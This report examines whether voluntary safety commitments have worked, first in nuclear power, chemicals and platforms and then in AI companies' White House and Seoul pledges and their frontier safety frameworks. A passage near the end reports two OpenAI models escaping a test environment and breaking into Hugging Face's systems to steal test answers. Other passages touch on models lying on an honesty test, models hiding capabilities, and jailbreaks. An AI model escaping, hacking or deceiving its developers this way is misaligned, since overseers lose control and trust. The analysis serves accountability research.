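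It is hard to tell how much of the improvement is due to INPO. Every operator joined, so researchers have no non-members to compare them with, and the government also tightened its own rules after the accident. Running time also measures reliability more directly than safety. The evidence that INPO succeeded therefore comes from weaker study designs than the evidence that Responsible Care failed to cut pollution, even though INPO has the better reputation.

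The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) doesn't publish its grades because it thinks plant staff would stop speaking frankly to inspectors if it did. The public has to rely on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which inspects the same plants and publishes its findings. When the NRC considered replacing some of its engineering inspections with self-assessments by the plants, the Union of Concerned Scientists objected that independent oversight was the public's "best and most reliable protection".

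### Why one accident threatened every operator

As the title of Rees's book suggests, each nuclear operator depended on how well the others ran their plants. The accident at Three Mile Island had stopped nuclear development across the country, even for companies with no connection to the plant. Operators could expect the public and the government to react even more strongly to a second accident.

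The Price-Anderson Act, the American law on nuclear liability, also requires every operator to contribute if an accident at any plant costs more than that plant's own insurance covers. This made a badly run plant in another state a direct financial risk to every operator. Devanney calls the arrangement a "suicide pact" and thinks it was why the operators founded INPO so quickly.

Electricity companies mostly served separate territories at regulated prices, so one could lend its best engineers to another without losing customers. They also made more money by running their reactors well. A reactor that runs 90% of the time produces 50% more electricity than one that runs 60% of the time, and most of its costs are the same either way. This made INPO's job much easier, because it was often asking companies to do something that would make them money rather than to give money up.

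### The platforms' disinformation code

In 2018 Facebook, Google, Twitter and Mozilla signed the EU Code of Practice on Disinformation. Their commitments included making political advertising more transparent and acting against fake accounts. Microsoft and TikTok joined later. The companies reported on their own progress, and much of what they reported was activity, such as the number of accounts they had removed, which is hard to interpret without knowing how many fake accounts were left. When the European Commission reviewed the code in 2020, it found that companies had applied it unevenly and had no common definitions or indicators.

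A stronger version followed in 2022, with 34 signatories and more detailed reporting. But companies could still choose which commitments to accept, and could leave. Twitter left in May 2023, seven months after Elon Musk bought it.

By then the EU had passed the Digital Services Act, which makes the largest platforms assess and reduce the risks they pose to society and undergo independent audits every year. The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. In February 2025 the Commission recognised the disinformation code as a code of conduct under the Act, effective that July. Signing is still voluntary, but auditors now check whether the largest platforms that signed have kept their commitments, and the Commission can use the code as a benchmark when judging whether a platform has obeyed the law. Twitter, now called X, left the code but is still subject to the Act.

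The prospect of enforcement also made some companies promise less. In January 2025 Google told the Commission that it would not add fact-checks to its search results or YouTube videos, and would drop the code's fact-checking commitments before the change took effect. Companies may make generous promises partly because nobody can enforce them, so legislators who plan to turn voluntary commitments into law shouldn't expect all of them to survive.

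### When companies keep a promise to police themselves

*Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) examines when a commitment to self-regulate leads to better compliance, using data on American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Facilities were more likely to follow through if regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and if they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of punishment. Facilities with a history of breaking the rules were significantly less likely to follow through.

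Perhaps surveillance helped and threats didn't because managers who volunteer believe in what they are doing, while managers who sign under threat mainly want the threat to go away. Regulators presumably also threaten the worst facilities more often, which could account for some of the difference. Either way, self-regulation worked least well for the companies that most needed to improve, and Short and Toffel conclude that it can't replace traditional enforcement.

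Self-regulation has failed in American investment banking and electricity. In 2004 the Securities and Exchange Commission let the largest investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. Its chairman ended the programme four years later and called it "fundamentally flawed", after firms such as Bear Stearns had failed to allow for a sharp fall in house prices. Electricity companies had persuaded the government to rely on their own plan for storing toxic coal ash. In 2008 a dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of it. The National Commission, which describes both cases, concludes that self-policing can supplement government oversight but can't replace it.

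### Do frontier AI companies meet the conditions?

In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, Andrew King, who co-wrote the 2000 study of Responsible Care, later listed what effective programmes have in common, including outside pressure, impartial checks on compliance and a forum for revising the rules. The cases here suggest a slightly longer list, which the table sets out. There are too few cases to tell which conditions are essential.

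| Condition | INPO | Responsible Care before 2002 | Disinformation code before 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared fate | Strong, through liability and public reaction | Moderate, through reputation | Weak |
| Few members | 22 today, including every operator | About 160 of 1,500 firms in 1996 | 34 signatories in 2022, of very different kinds |
| Measurable performance | Yes | Yes, but the programme set no targets | Poor |
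| Sanctions | Poor grades, higher premiums, suspension | Expulsion, never used by 2000 | None |
| Credible regulator | Yes | Yes for pollution law, but not for the programme | Only after the Digital Services Act |

A disaster at one frontier AI company would harm the others to some extent. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that an "AI Three Mile Island" would damage the whole industry's reputation. Any law that state legislators pass in response to the recent hacking incidents would apply to careful companies too. But no law makes Google pay for an accident at OpenAI. The companies also compete for the same customers, so one company's disaster might bring its rivals business. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, describes an existential race for market share, which nuclear operators never had. An AI company that let a competitor's engineers spend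 two weeks examining its unreleased models would give away some of its most valuable secrets.

The number of companies is more encouraging. Only six signed the 2026 White House accord, fewer than INPO has members, and a small group can more easily notice when someone cheats. But INPO covers every American operator, because nobody can run a reactor without a federal licence. A new AI developer needs no equivalent licence, so it can enter the market without joining the accord, and an American agreement doesn't bind developers elsewhere. King and Lenox also note that antitrust law often limits how far an industry association can punish its members, so even a small group may struggle to discipline a member.

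The biggest gap between AI and these industries is in measurement. King and Lenox could test Responsible Care only because the law made factories report their emissions of each chemical, and they warned that a similar study would be almost impossible in many industries. AI companies can count some things, such as intrusions by their models into other organisations' computers, much as INPO counts emergency shutdowns, but they can't measure the chance that a model will help someone build a weapon. Models also change faster than reactors. An inspection every two years makes sense for a reactor that runs for decades, but an AI company may replace its best model several times in those two years.

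A company that breaks the accord risks embarrassment and perhaps the government's displeasure. Insurers could add a financial penalty, and Trout proposes making insurance against catastrophe compulsory. A company could also give some of its staff a veto. After the submarine USS Thresher sank in 1963 with 129 people aboard, the US Navy set up a safety system in which the managers responsible for cost and schedule can choose only from designs that a separate technical authority has approved. By the time of the National Commission's report, the Navy had lost no submarine certified under that system. An AI company could copy this arrangement, but its chief executive could abolish it when a rival was about to release a better model.

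The EU has a regulator in its AI Office, but the United States has no federal agency that can shut down an AI model as the NRC can a reactor. Linda Griffin of Mozilla, which had itself signed the disinformation code, made a similar complaint about the 2023 White House commitments. In *How to Avoid Repeating the Self-Regulatory Fallacy with AI* (2023), she called a promise without penalties or a watchdog "nothing more than a handshake agreement". The lack of a regulator matters more when reviews are secret. INPO can keep its grades private because the NRC inspects the same plants separately, but the White House's 2026 framework for reviewing AI models is private and has no public inspection alongside it.

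Even if AI companies met all of these conditions, INPO would be an imperfect model for them. Its inspectors help operators run a familiar kind of machine well, and don't have to decide whether the industry should build a more dangerous one. Frontier AI companies regularly make that decision, and a more capable model can bring them both more revenue and more risk. Nuclear operators also organised themselves only after the accident at Three Mile Island, as the chemical companies did after Bhopal. Three Mile Island was a useful warning because it frightened the industry without causing mass casualties, and AI companies can't count on their first serious accident being so mild.

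## Did AI companies keep the promises they made to governments in 2023 and 2024?

AI companies partly kept their promises. By the end of 2024, the companies that made the eight White House commitments had published evidence of doing, on average, a little over half of what they had promised. Twelve of the twenty companies that signed the Seoul commitments had published a safety framework by December 2025, ten months after the original deadline. The promises were often worded so loosely that it is hard to say what would count as breaking them.

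### Scoring the White House commitments

The White House did not arrange inspections for its 2023 commitments like those INPO carries out at nuclear plants, so Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to check them from the outside in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and answered each one for all 16 signatories. A company got a point for a question if its own public documents, up to 31 December 2024, showed that the answer was yes. News reports and leaks didn't count.

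The companies' commitments included "empowering trust and safety teams", the staff who deal with abuse of a product. Wang and colleagues gave a company the point if it named such a team and indicated in its documents that the team had adequate resources or the authority to act. Only Google and Inflection earned it. Both had made safety assessments part of their launch preparations and authorised their teams to block malicious users.

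The average score was 52% according to the Wang and colleagues abstract, and 53% according to the Wang and colleagues detailed results. OpenAI came top with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 13%, but it had joined only five months before the cut-off date. Scores also varied widely between commitments:

| Commitment | Average score | Companies scoring zero |
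|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated audio and images | 92% | 1 |
| Public reporting | 64% | 0 |
| Research on risks to society | 55% | 0 |
| Sharing information about risks | 53% | 0 |
| Red-teaming | 35% | 6 |
| Using AI on society's greatest challenges | 35% | 5 |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% | 8 |
| Securing model weights | 17% | 11 |

The last row comes from the paper's summary. The paper's detailed table gives 23% and ten zeros, because Palantir gets full marks for securing model weights there but none in the summary. Either way, it was the worst result of the eight. Poor security can have serious consequences, because a thief who copies a model's weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards.

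The highest average score, for marking AI-generated audio and images, is inflated because companies that make no audio or image models received the points automatically. The eight companies that do make them averaged 84%, which is still higher than the average for any other commitment.

All 16 companies published what their models can do. Wang and colleagues attribute this to market forces, because a list of capabilities also advertises the model. Only five published the results of safety evaluations. Seven published evidence that their own staff red-teamed their models, and only Anthropic and OpenAI showed that their red-teaming covered every type of risk named in the commitment. This is roughly what you would expect if companies put more effort into what customers notice and value.

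### What a zero means

The study's main limitation is that a company that kept a promise but published nothing about it would score zero on that promise. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything, so a zero on any of the other seven doesn't prove that the company broke its promise.

The limitation matters most for model weights. Companies have good reason not to describe their defences in detail, because doing so could help a thief. Some of the signatories also do little model development and have few weights to protect. So the low average is better evidence that the public can't check this promise than that companies are careless. But at least one company had published evidence on each of the three questions about weights, so the others could probably disclose more than they do.

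The scoring could also be too generous, because the researchers took companies' statements at face value and gave credit for good steps even when a company's other conduct worked against those steps. For example, Meta earned the point for protecting children because it partners with two child-protection organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting child sexual exploitation there.

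Two of the researchers scored every question separately and agreed on 363 of the 480 answers, or 76%. Two people answering at random would agree about half the time. The group settled the other 117 answers by discussion, and attributed many of the disagreements to ambiguous commitments. A score of 37% is clearly worse than 80%, but small differences between companies' scores probably don't mean much.

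The study also can't show that the promises changed what companies did. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and the eight that signed that September averaged 45%. Both groups had at least fifteen months to act before the cut-off. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's ordinary business practices matched the commitments better. If so, some of the highest scorers would have done well without promising anything.

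### Promises that are hard to break

A bug bounty is a reward for outsiders who find flaws in a company's software. The companies promised to offer bounties, contests or prizes for reporting weaknesses in their AI systems, or to add those systems to their existing bounty programmes. The commitment doesn't specify which flaws a programme must cover.

That left companies a lot of room. A year after the first companies signed, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* reported that the programmes at Google, Microsoft and Meta excluded jailbreaks (ways of getting round a model's safeguards). Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who rates AI companies on safety, told Transformer that a programme with many such exclusions "arguably complies with the commitment". A company could therefore keep this promise while paying nobody to look for jailbreaks,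 which are among the flaws that matter most for misuse.

OpenAI's programme excluded all problems with its models, which Stein-Perlman considered a breach of the commitment. Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI full marks for the same commitment, but they used evidence from up to five months later, and OpenAI may have widened its programme in the meantime. Neither the promise nor a yes-or-no score distinguishes a generous programme from a narrow one.

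Red-teaming has the same problem. OpenAI got full marks for it too, but a Washington Post article cited by Transformer reported that the company rushed its internal testing of GPT-4o into a single week and planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to launch. Both accounts could be accurate, because the companies never said how much red-teaming they would do. Grant Fergusson of EPIC, a digital policy advocacy group, complained that outsiders don't know the results of companies' red-teaming or exactly what the companies are testing for.

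Another gap was that the commitments covered only some models. Under the July 2023 version, a company could have released a model slightly weaker than GPT-4, OpenAI's best at the time, without having to publish a report on it. The September version partly closed this gap by covering any model more powerful than the signatory's own best.

A company can usually interpret wording like this in a way that it has satisfied. Meta claimed to have met the commitment on sharing information by publishing documents about its models, but Wang and colleagues counted only information that went beyond public disclosure. Salesforce claimed credit for a bug bounty programme without specifying that it covered the company's AI systems. Anthropic did better by publishing a web page that lists each of its commitments beside what it has done about them. The page is still Anthropic's own account, but critics can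 check its specific claims.

### Who published a safety framework?

The Seoul commitments of May 2024 were more demanding. The companies promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they couldn't keep its risks below the thresholds they had set (quoted in Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*). Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher, particularly welcomed this promise in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*, but thought regulation would have to accompany it.

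The original signatories promised to publish safety frameworks by the French summit in February 2025. Outsiders can check whether a company did this, but they can't easily tell whether it would really abandon a valuable model.

Sixteen companies signed at first, and 01.AI, Magic, MiniMax and Nvidia joined later, making twenty. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, counted twelve published frameworks in March 2025 (*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*). Its December 2025 update also lists twelve, so the total hadn't risen in the nine months after the deadline passed. Ten of the twelve came from the original signatories, and the other two from Magic and Nvidia.

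Counts of the companies that failed to publish a framework differ, mainly because two cases are ambiguous. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* names six companies with no framework: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. It lists IBM and Samsung separately. IBM had summarised its existing governance practices without setting out how it would manage severe risks, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices such as phones. Zhang and colleagues count both as failures, for a total of eight out of twenty.

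A company could also publish a framework that left out some of what it had promised to include. The Midas Project, which tracks AI companies' promises, applied a strict test soon after the deadline. According to Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025), most of the original sixteen companies, including Mistral, Meta and xAI, had missed at least one part of the promise. Meta had published a framework by then, and xAI a draft.

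According to METR's update, nine of the twelve frameworks contained thresholds for dangerous capabilities, nine contained conditions for halting deployment, and eight contained conditions for halting development. Only six contained all three: those of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, G42, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Amazon and xAI had conditions for halting deployment but not development, Magic and Nvidia had conditions for halting development but not deployment, and Cohere had neither. Fewer than a third of the signatories had therefore published a framework that fully included the central Seoul promise. In February 2026, one of the six, Anthropic, dropped its commitment to unilaterally pause development.

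### Releasing the model before the report

Publishing a framework also doesn't guarantee that a company will report on each new model in time. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, available to the public on 25 March 2025. It published the first model card, a short document describing the model and its safety tests, about three weeks later. Google explained that it considered this first version experimental. It said it had already tested the model for safety and would publish a card when the model became generally available.

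By that reasoning Google was early, because general availability came in June. Sixty British parliamentarians disagreed and accused Google in August 2025 of breaking its Seoul promise. Google replied that it was keeping its public commitments.

Neither the White House commitments nor the Seoul ones set a deadline for reporting on a new model, so Google can reasonably argue that it followed their wording. Its argument that it followed their purpose is weaker, because people were already using the "experimental" version during the three weeks when nobody outside the company could read the results of its safety tests. If a company can decide when a model counts as released, it can also decide when its duty to report begins.

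xAI had less of an excuse. It had committed in its own framework to share evaluation results, and then released its Grok 4 model in July 2025 without a model card, as Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, point out.

### How good are the frameworks?

Stelling and colleagues, who work for the risk management organisation SaferAI, graded the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria. They took the criteria from established risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them (including deciding how much risk is acceptable), reducing them with safeguards, and governing the whole process.

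Scores for each criterion ranged from 0% for no mention to 100% for an exemplary commitment. One criterion was whether a company had committed to test its models at regular intervals. Anthropic got 100% because it had specified both a time interval and an increase in computing power that would trigger a new test. Naver, a South Korean company, got 90% for promising a test every three months or whenever performance rose sixfold. Seven of the twelve companies got 10% or less.

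In the revised version of the study, overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with OpenAI just behind at 33%. The median was 18%. G42, a company from the United Arab Emirates, came third with 24%, but SaferAI had helped write its framework.

Stelling and colleagues also calculated what a company would score if it copied the best existing practice on every criterion. To see how this works, imagine two companies and two criteria. One company scores 80% and 20%, and the other scores 20% and 80%. Each averages 50%, but a company that copied the better practice on both would score 80%. Across the real frameworks, the result was 54%:

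| Area | Median | Best company | Copying the best practice on every criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) | 47% |
| Analysing risks | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 34% (Anthropic) | 54% |

So the typical company could triple its score by adopting practices that other companies have already written down. Stelling and colleagues warn that a practice that suits one company may not suit another, and that the score is based on written policies, while a company may do more or less than it writes down.

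Some parts of the frameworks were stronger. Ten of the twelve companies scored at least 50% for explaining how they decide whether to go ahead with a model. Amazon wrote nearly three pages on the security of its systems. Anthropic promised to let staff report breaches anonymously and not to use contracts to stop former employees from raising safety concerns in public.

But no company committed to a process for discovering kinds of risk it hadn't already thought of. Nine scored zero on this, and the others scored no more than 10%. The companies test mainly for familiar dangers such as weapons and hacking, although a new model may be able to do things nobody predicted.

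No company stated a complete risk tolerance. OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, but didn't say what probability of that harm it would accept. xAI set lower figures for misuse, more than 100 deaths or $1 billion of damage, and gave no tolerance for loss of control. An outsider can't tell from either definition whether a 1 in 100 chance of such harm would stop a release.

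Internal audit was the other big gap. Seven companies scored zero, including OpenAI, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia. Microsoft scored highest, at 50%, because its ordinary internal audits cover its framework, but it didn't make clear whether the auditors would examine the risks themselves or just the paperwork.

### Is it unfair to expect more from a young field?

Nuclear power and aviation developed their methods over decades, often by learning from accidents. Stelling and colleagues call their criteria aspirational and don't claim that any company could meet them all today. They also didn't grade a nuclear operator or an airline the same way, so the 34% can't be compared with a score from outside AI. A careful company in an established industry might not get close to 100% if it were graded on one public document.

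The field's youth is a good explanation for the low scores on analysing risks. Even a company that copied every rival's best work would score only 39%, and nobody may yet know how to estimate the chance that a model will cause a catastrophe. The same explanation largely applies to safeguards against loss of control, where the median score was 6% and the necessary research is unfinished.

Inexperience explains the low scores for governance much less well. Banks have long had risk officers, board committees and internal auditors, and a company can appoint an auditor without solving any scientific problem. The typical company scored 20% in this area when it could have reached 75% by copying its rivals. Inexperience also doesn't fully explain the failure to look for unknown risks. An early version of OpenAI's framework included a dedicated effort to identify new categories of risk, but the later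 version that Stelling and colleagues graded has no equivalent.

Documents also show only part of what a company does. Meta scored slightly higher than Google DeepMind in this study because it had made more explicit written commitments on some points. But AI Lab Watch, a website that also considers companies' conduct, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. The AI Safety Index, another set of ratings, ranked Google DeepMind higher too.

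Similarly, companies outside the leading five had the best score on 16 of the 65 criteria. The leaders may be able to learn from them. But Stelling and colleagues also raise the possibility that a company with less dangerous models can promise more because it doesn't expect to have to act on the promise.

### "May" and "as appropriate"

A promise to act "as appropriate" lets the company decide what is appropriate. In the Seoul commitments, the companies agreed to assess risks before deploying a model and, "as appropriate", before and during its training. Stelling and colleagues found similar wording throughout the companies' frameworks and scored them lower for it. For instance, xAI wrote that it "may" temporarily shut down a system if the risks were "material and unjustifiable", but didn't define either word.

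Companies have decent reasons to keep some flexibility. A test may turn out to be useless, or a danger may arise that they didn't foresee, and a rigid rule could then force them to do something foolish. But a framework is supposed to settle some decisions in advance, before a finished model and pressure to sell it make them harder, and it can't do that if every important step is optional.

Two companies revised their frameworks during Stelling and colleagues' study, and both weakened parts of them. In February 2025 xAI committed to notify law enforcement "immediately" in certain cases, but by August it had changed this to "we may notify". It also removed a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. In addition, it removed some specific capability thresholds, which Grok 4 had already exceeded in tests of hacking ability.

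Google DeepMind made comparable changes in September 2025. The old version of its policy set a threshold for models that substantially speed up AI research, and gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate as an example. The new version refers only to "historical rates". Google DeepMind also replaced the names of three internal councils that might review decisions with a reference to an "appropriate governance function". It added a provision that lets it consider how much risk a model would add to what competitors' models already pose. A company that reasons this way can relax its safeguards when its rivals relax theirs.

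A company can revise its approach without breaking its promises. In the text reproduced by AGORA, the Seoul signatories expected their approaches to evolve, and promised to explain any changes and their reasons in public updates. Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for several of the changes at xAI and Google DeepMind. Without one, outsiders can't tell whether a company has learned something or merely given itself more freedom. In 2026, Anthropic published lengthy reasons when it dropped its commitment to pause. Anthropic may therefore have complied with the Seoul rules on revisions while giving up a much more important promise than the other two did.

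### What the promises achieved

Before the Seoul summit, only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published detailed safety policies, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024). Nine more companies had done so by March 2025, though no law required it at the time. The most obvious explanation is that they had publicly promised to publish one by a set date, although some might have written one anyway or hoped to discourage stricter regulation.

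Outside testing also became more common. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements giving the US AI Safety Institute, a government body, direct access to their models to assess the risks. This was a real change at two important companies, but it was not yet a general practice. Only these two of the 16 White House signatories earned the point for sharing information with the government.

Several people told Transformer that the White House commitments were a good first step, because they were quicker and more flexible than legislation and let policymakers see possible rules in action. Chris Painter of METR said that voluntary testing couldn't be enough indefinitely, and wanted "external assessments with teeth". Later events partly support the case for starting with promises, because legislators could copy an idea that companies had already tried and could hardly call impossible. The European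 Union included safety frameworks in its code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. California made them compulsory for large developers from January 2026, and New York will do the same from January 2027.

California's law also requires developers to follow their own frameworks, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. This encourages companies to keep their promises but also to promise less, since a company can reduce its risk of a fine by writing "may" instead of "will" in its framework. Google dropped its fact-checking commitments as the EU prepared to enforce the disinformation code, and xAI and Google DeepMind weakened their frameworks in the same few months that the EU and California were giving such documents legal weight. The timing of the framework changes may be a coincidence, since xAI and Google DeepMind also had new models to release.

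## What happens when a safety promise stands in the way of a release?

Companies have usually gone ahead with the release and changed or reinterpreted the promise. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each loosened an important commitment between February 2025 and February 2026, and all three cited competition. But the promises still have some value, because in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic also held models back even though this put them at some disadvantage.

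Suppose a company has promised not to release any model that scores above 50 on a test of dangerous ability, and its new model scores 70. The company could break the promise by releasing the model anyway, rewrite the promise by first raising the limit to 80, or technically keep it by deciding that the test doesn't apply to this kind of model. Outsiders can easily spot a broken promise, and they can spot a rewritten one if the company publishes both versions. But they may need to know a good deal about the model to recognise when a promise has been kept only technically.

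xAI came close to this example in August 2025. According to Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, its framework ruled out deploying any model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. A week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. xAI argued that the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher, who draws on the Midas Project's tracking of companies' promises, counts this as ignoring the rules, and notes that loss of control is arguably a bigger risk with a model that acts on its own. A later xAI model scored 49%. It may have been more honest, or xAI may have trained it with the test in mind.

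### Google's pledge on weapons

Google published its AI principles in 2018, after employees protested against a Pentagon drone contract. They included a list of things Google would not build, such as weapons whose main purpose is to injure people and surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. In February 2025 Google replaced the list with a promise of human oversight and respect for international law and human rights. It said that countries were competing for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead.

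Because the old wording was fairly definite, Google had to remove it where critics could see the change. The new wording is loose enough that Google could defend almost any lawful military contract under it.

Other companies have made similar changes. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), a set of grades from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta as companies that once banned military uses and now seek defence work. If only one company keeps such a ban, the main effect is that its rivals get the contracts.

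Anthropic did keep a narrower limit, and lost a Pentagon contract as a result. It had refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its model because of concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. Journalists later asked its chief executive, Dario Amodei, about the model's possible role in a strike that reportedly killed around 120 children. Amodei did not know how the military had used the system, and a company can't easily enforce limits on uses it can't see. He still maintained that the use hadn't crossed the company's red lines, because a human had made the final decision.

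### OpenAI's clause about its rivals

Under the first version of its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework (December 2023), OpenAI could release only models whose risk was "medium" or lower with safeguards in place. The second version, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dropped the "low" and "medium" levels, which OpenAI said had played no part in practice. OpenAI can now release a model with "High" capability if its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. This isn't obviously weaker, since both versions depend on how well the safeguards work. OpenAI also removed persuasion, including political manipulation, from the framework and left it to its other policies.

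The more controversial change lets OpenAI lower its own requirements for a type of risk if another developer releases a model with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened and judge that lowering its requirements won't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce that it is lowering them and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this clause when OpenAI published it.

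The reasoning makes sense for a single company. Suppose an unprotected rival model has raised the yearly chance of a serious cyberattack from 1% to 3%. Attackers who already have that model gain little from a second one, so if OpenAI relaxed its safeguards, the chance might rise only to 3.1%. But a third and a fourth company could then make the same argument. None would have much reason to restore its safeguards first, since doing so alone would reduce the risk only slightly.

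OpenAI must keep its safeguards "more protective" than the rival's, which helps, but OpenAI chooses the margin. If the rival's safeguards stop 10% of attacks, safeguards that stop 11% meet the requirement. OpenAI promises to share information to support its claim that its safeguards are more protective, but it decides for itself whether it has met the conditions.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

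In February 2026 OpenAI released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, and for the first time treated a model as having High cybersecurity capability. OpenAI said in the *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* that it was "activating the associated safeguards", although it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that threshold. The Midas Project accused OpenAI of leaving out one of those safeguards, the protection against misalignment. A misaligned model works against its developer's intentions, for example by deceiving the developer or hiding what it can do.

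The disagreement is about how to read a table in the framework. OpenAI had listed protection against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment" in the column of required safeguards, with no further condition. In the risk column, it had written that a model able to get around OpenAI's controls would be dangerous "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out long tasks without human direction. OpenAI argued that this condition also applied to the safeguards. GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown long-range autonomy, so OpenAI didn't think the model needed the protection.

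This reading has some basis, because the safeguards are meant to address the risks listed beside them. But *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests and its own experts. OpenAI also called its own wording "ambiguous" and clarified it in the safety report released with the model. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, didn't find the wording ambiguous. Gallagher reports that two other commentators agreed with Calvin.

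OpenAI therefore either broke its promise or met only its literal terms, and no outsider had the authority to decide which before the release. The dispute may become the first test of California's new law.

In July, two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. They reportedly worked on their own for days, which looks a lot like long-range autonomy. Several experts told Nolan, for *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models…*, that the models seemed to have reached "Critical", the highest level in OpenAI's framework. At that level, OpenAI must halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

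One definition of Critical requires a model to find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels". Even Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project and thought the models had reached Critical, accepted that this wording left room for dispute. OpenAI didn't answer Nolan's question directly. It later said it had rated one of the two models, GPT-5.6 Sol, as High.

Google relied on a generous reading of its own framework in the same month as the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute. It had promised new risk evaluations whenever an update brought a "material increase in performance". On 12 February it updated the Deep Think mode of Gemini 3. The updated mode scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google first said its evaluations of the older model still applied, then said it had done additional ones. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher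 suspects that the updated Deep Think was already running on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

### Anthropic gives up its promise to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It required a matching set of safeguards for any model that reached a given level of dangerous ability. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic as saying that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the safeguards aren't ready. In October 2024 Anthropic reaffirmed that it would not train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

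Anthropic removed this commitment on 24 February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following" those recommendations alone. Its remaining promises to delay "highly capable" models, such as one that could compress two years of past AI progress into one year, depend on its competitors.

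| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic is clearly ahead | To delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
| All competitors with such models can make a strong safety case | To match or exceed their safety, and delay if necessary |
| One competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could afford | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
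| A careless competitor is level or ahead | No promise to delay |

Anthropic lists only the first three situations. Its critics worry most about the fourth, in which Anthropic thinks a pause could do harm. It argues that if careful companies stop while careless ones continue, the careless ones will set the pace and the careful ones will no longer be able to do safety research on the best models.

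Anthropic (2026) also found its thresholds harder to apply than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing those tests didn't show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, and the results were still ambiguous. By the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available.

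Some of the later safeguards may also be impossible for any one company to put in place. RAND, a research organisation, described the security needed to stop the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible". Anthropic considered defining the later safeguards loosely enough to meet them easily, but decided that this would undermine the spirit of the policy, so it openly rewrote the promise instead.

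### Karnofsky's defence of the change

Holden Karnofsky helped METR develop the idea of these policies in 2023, and later led the rewrite at Anthropic. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) writes that the old policy did some good. It got many departments to cooperate on stopping people from using jailbreaks to get help with chemical and biological weapons, and Karnofsky doubts that Anthropic would have managed this without something like it. That goal was ambitious but achievable, whereas the next ones, such as protecting model weights from state-backed hackers, couldn't be met in time unless Anthropic paused, possibly for years.

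Anthropic would have had to pause or slow down, at great cost to the company, if it had found that a model had crossed one of the next thresholds. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that the models lacked the dangerous abilities. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls, but he expects its reports to be more honest when a bad result carries no automatic penalty.

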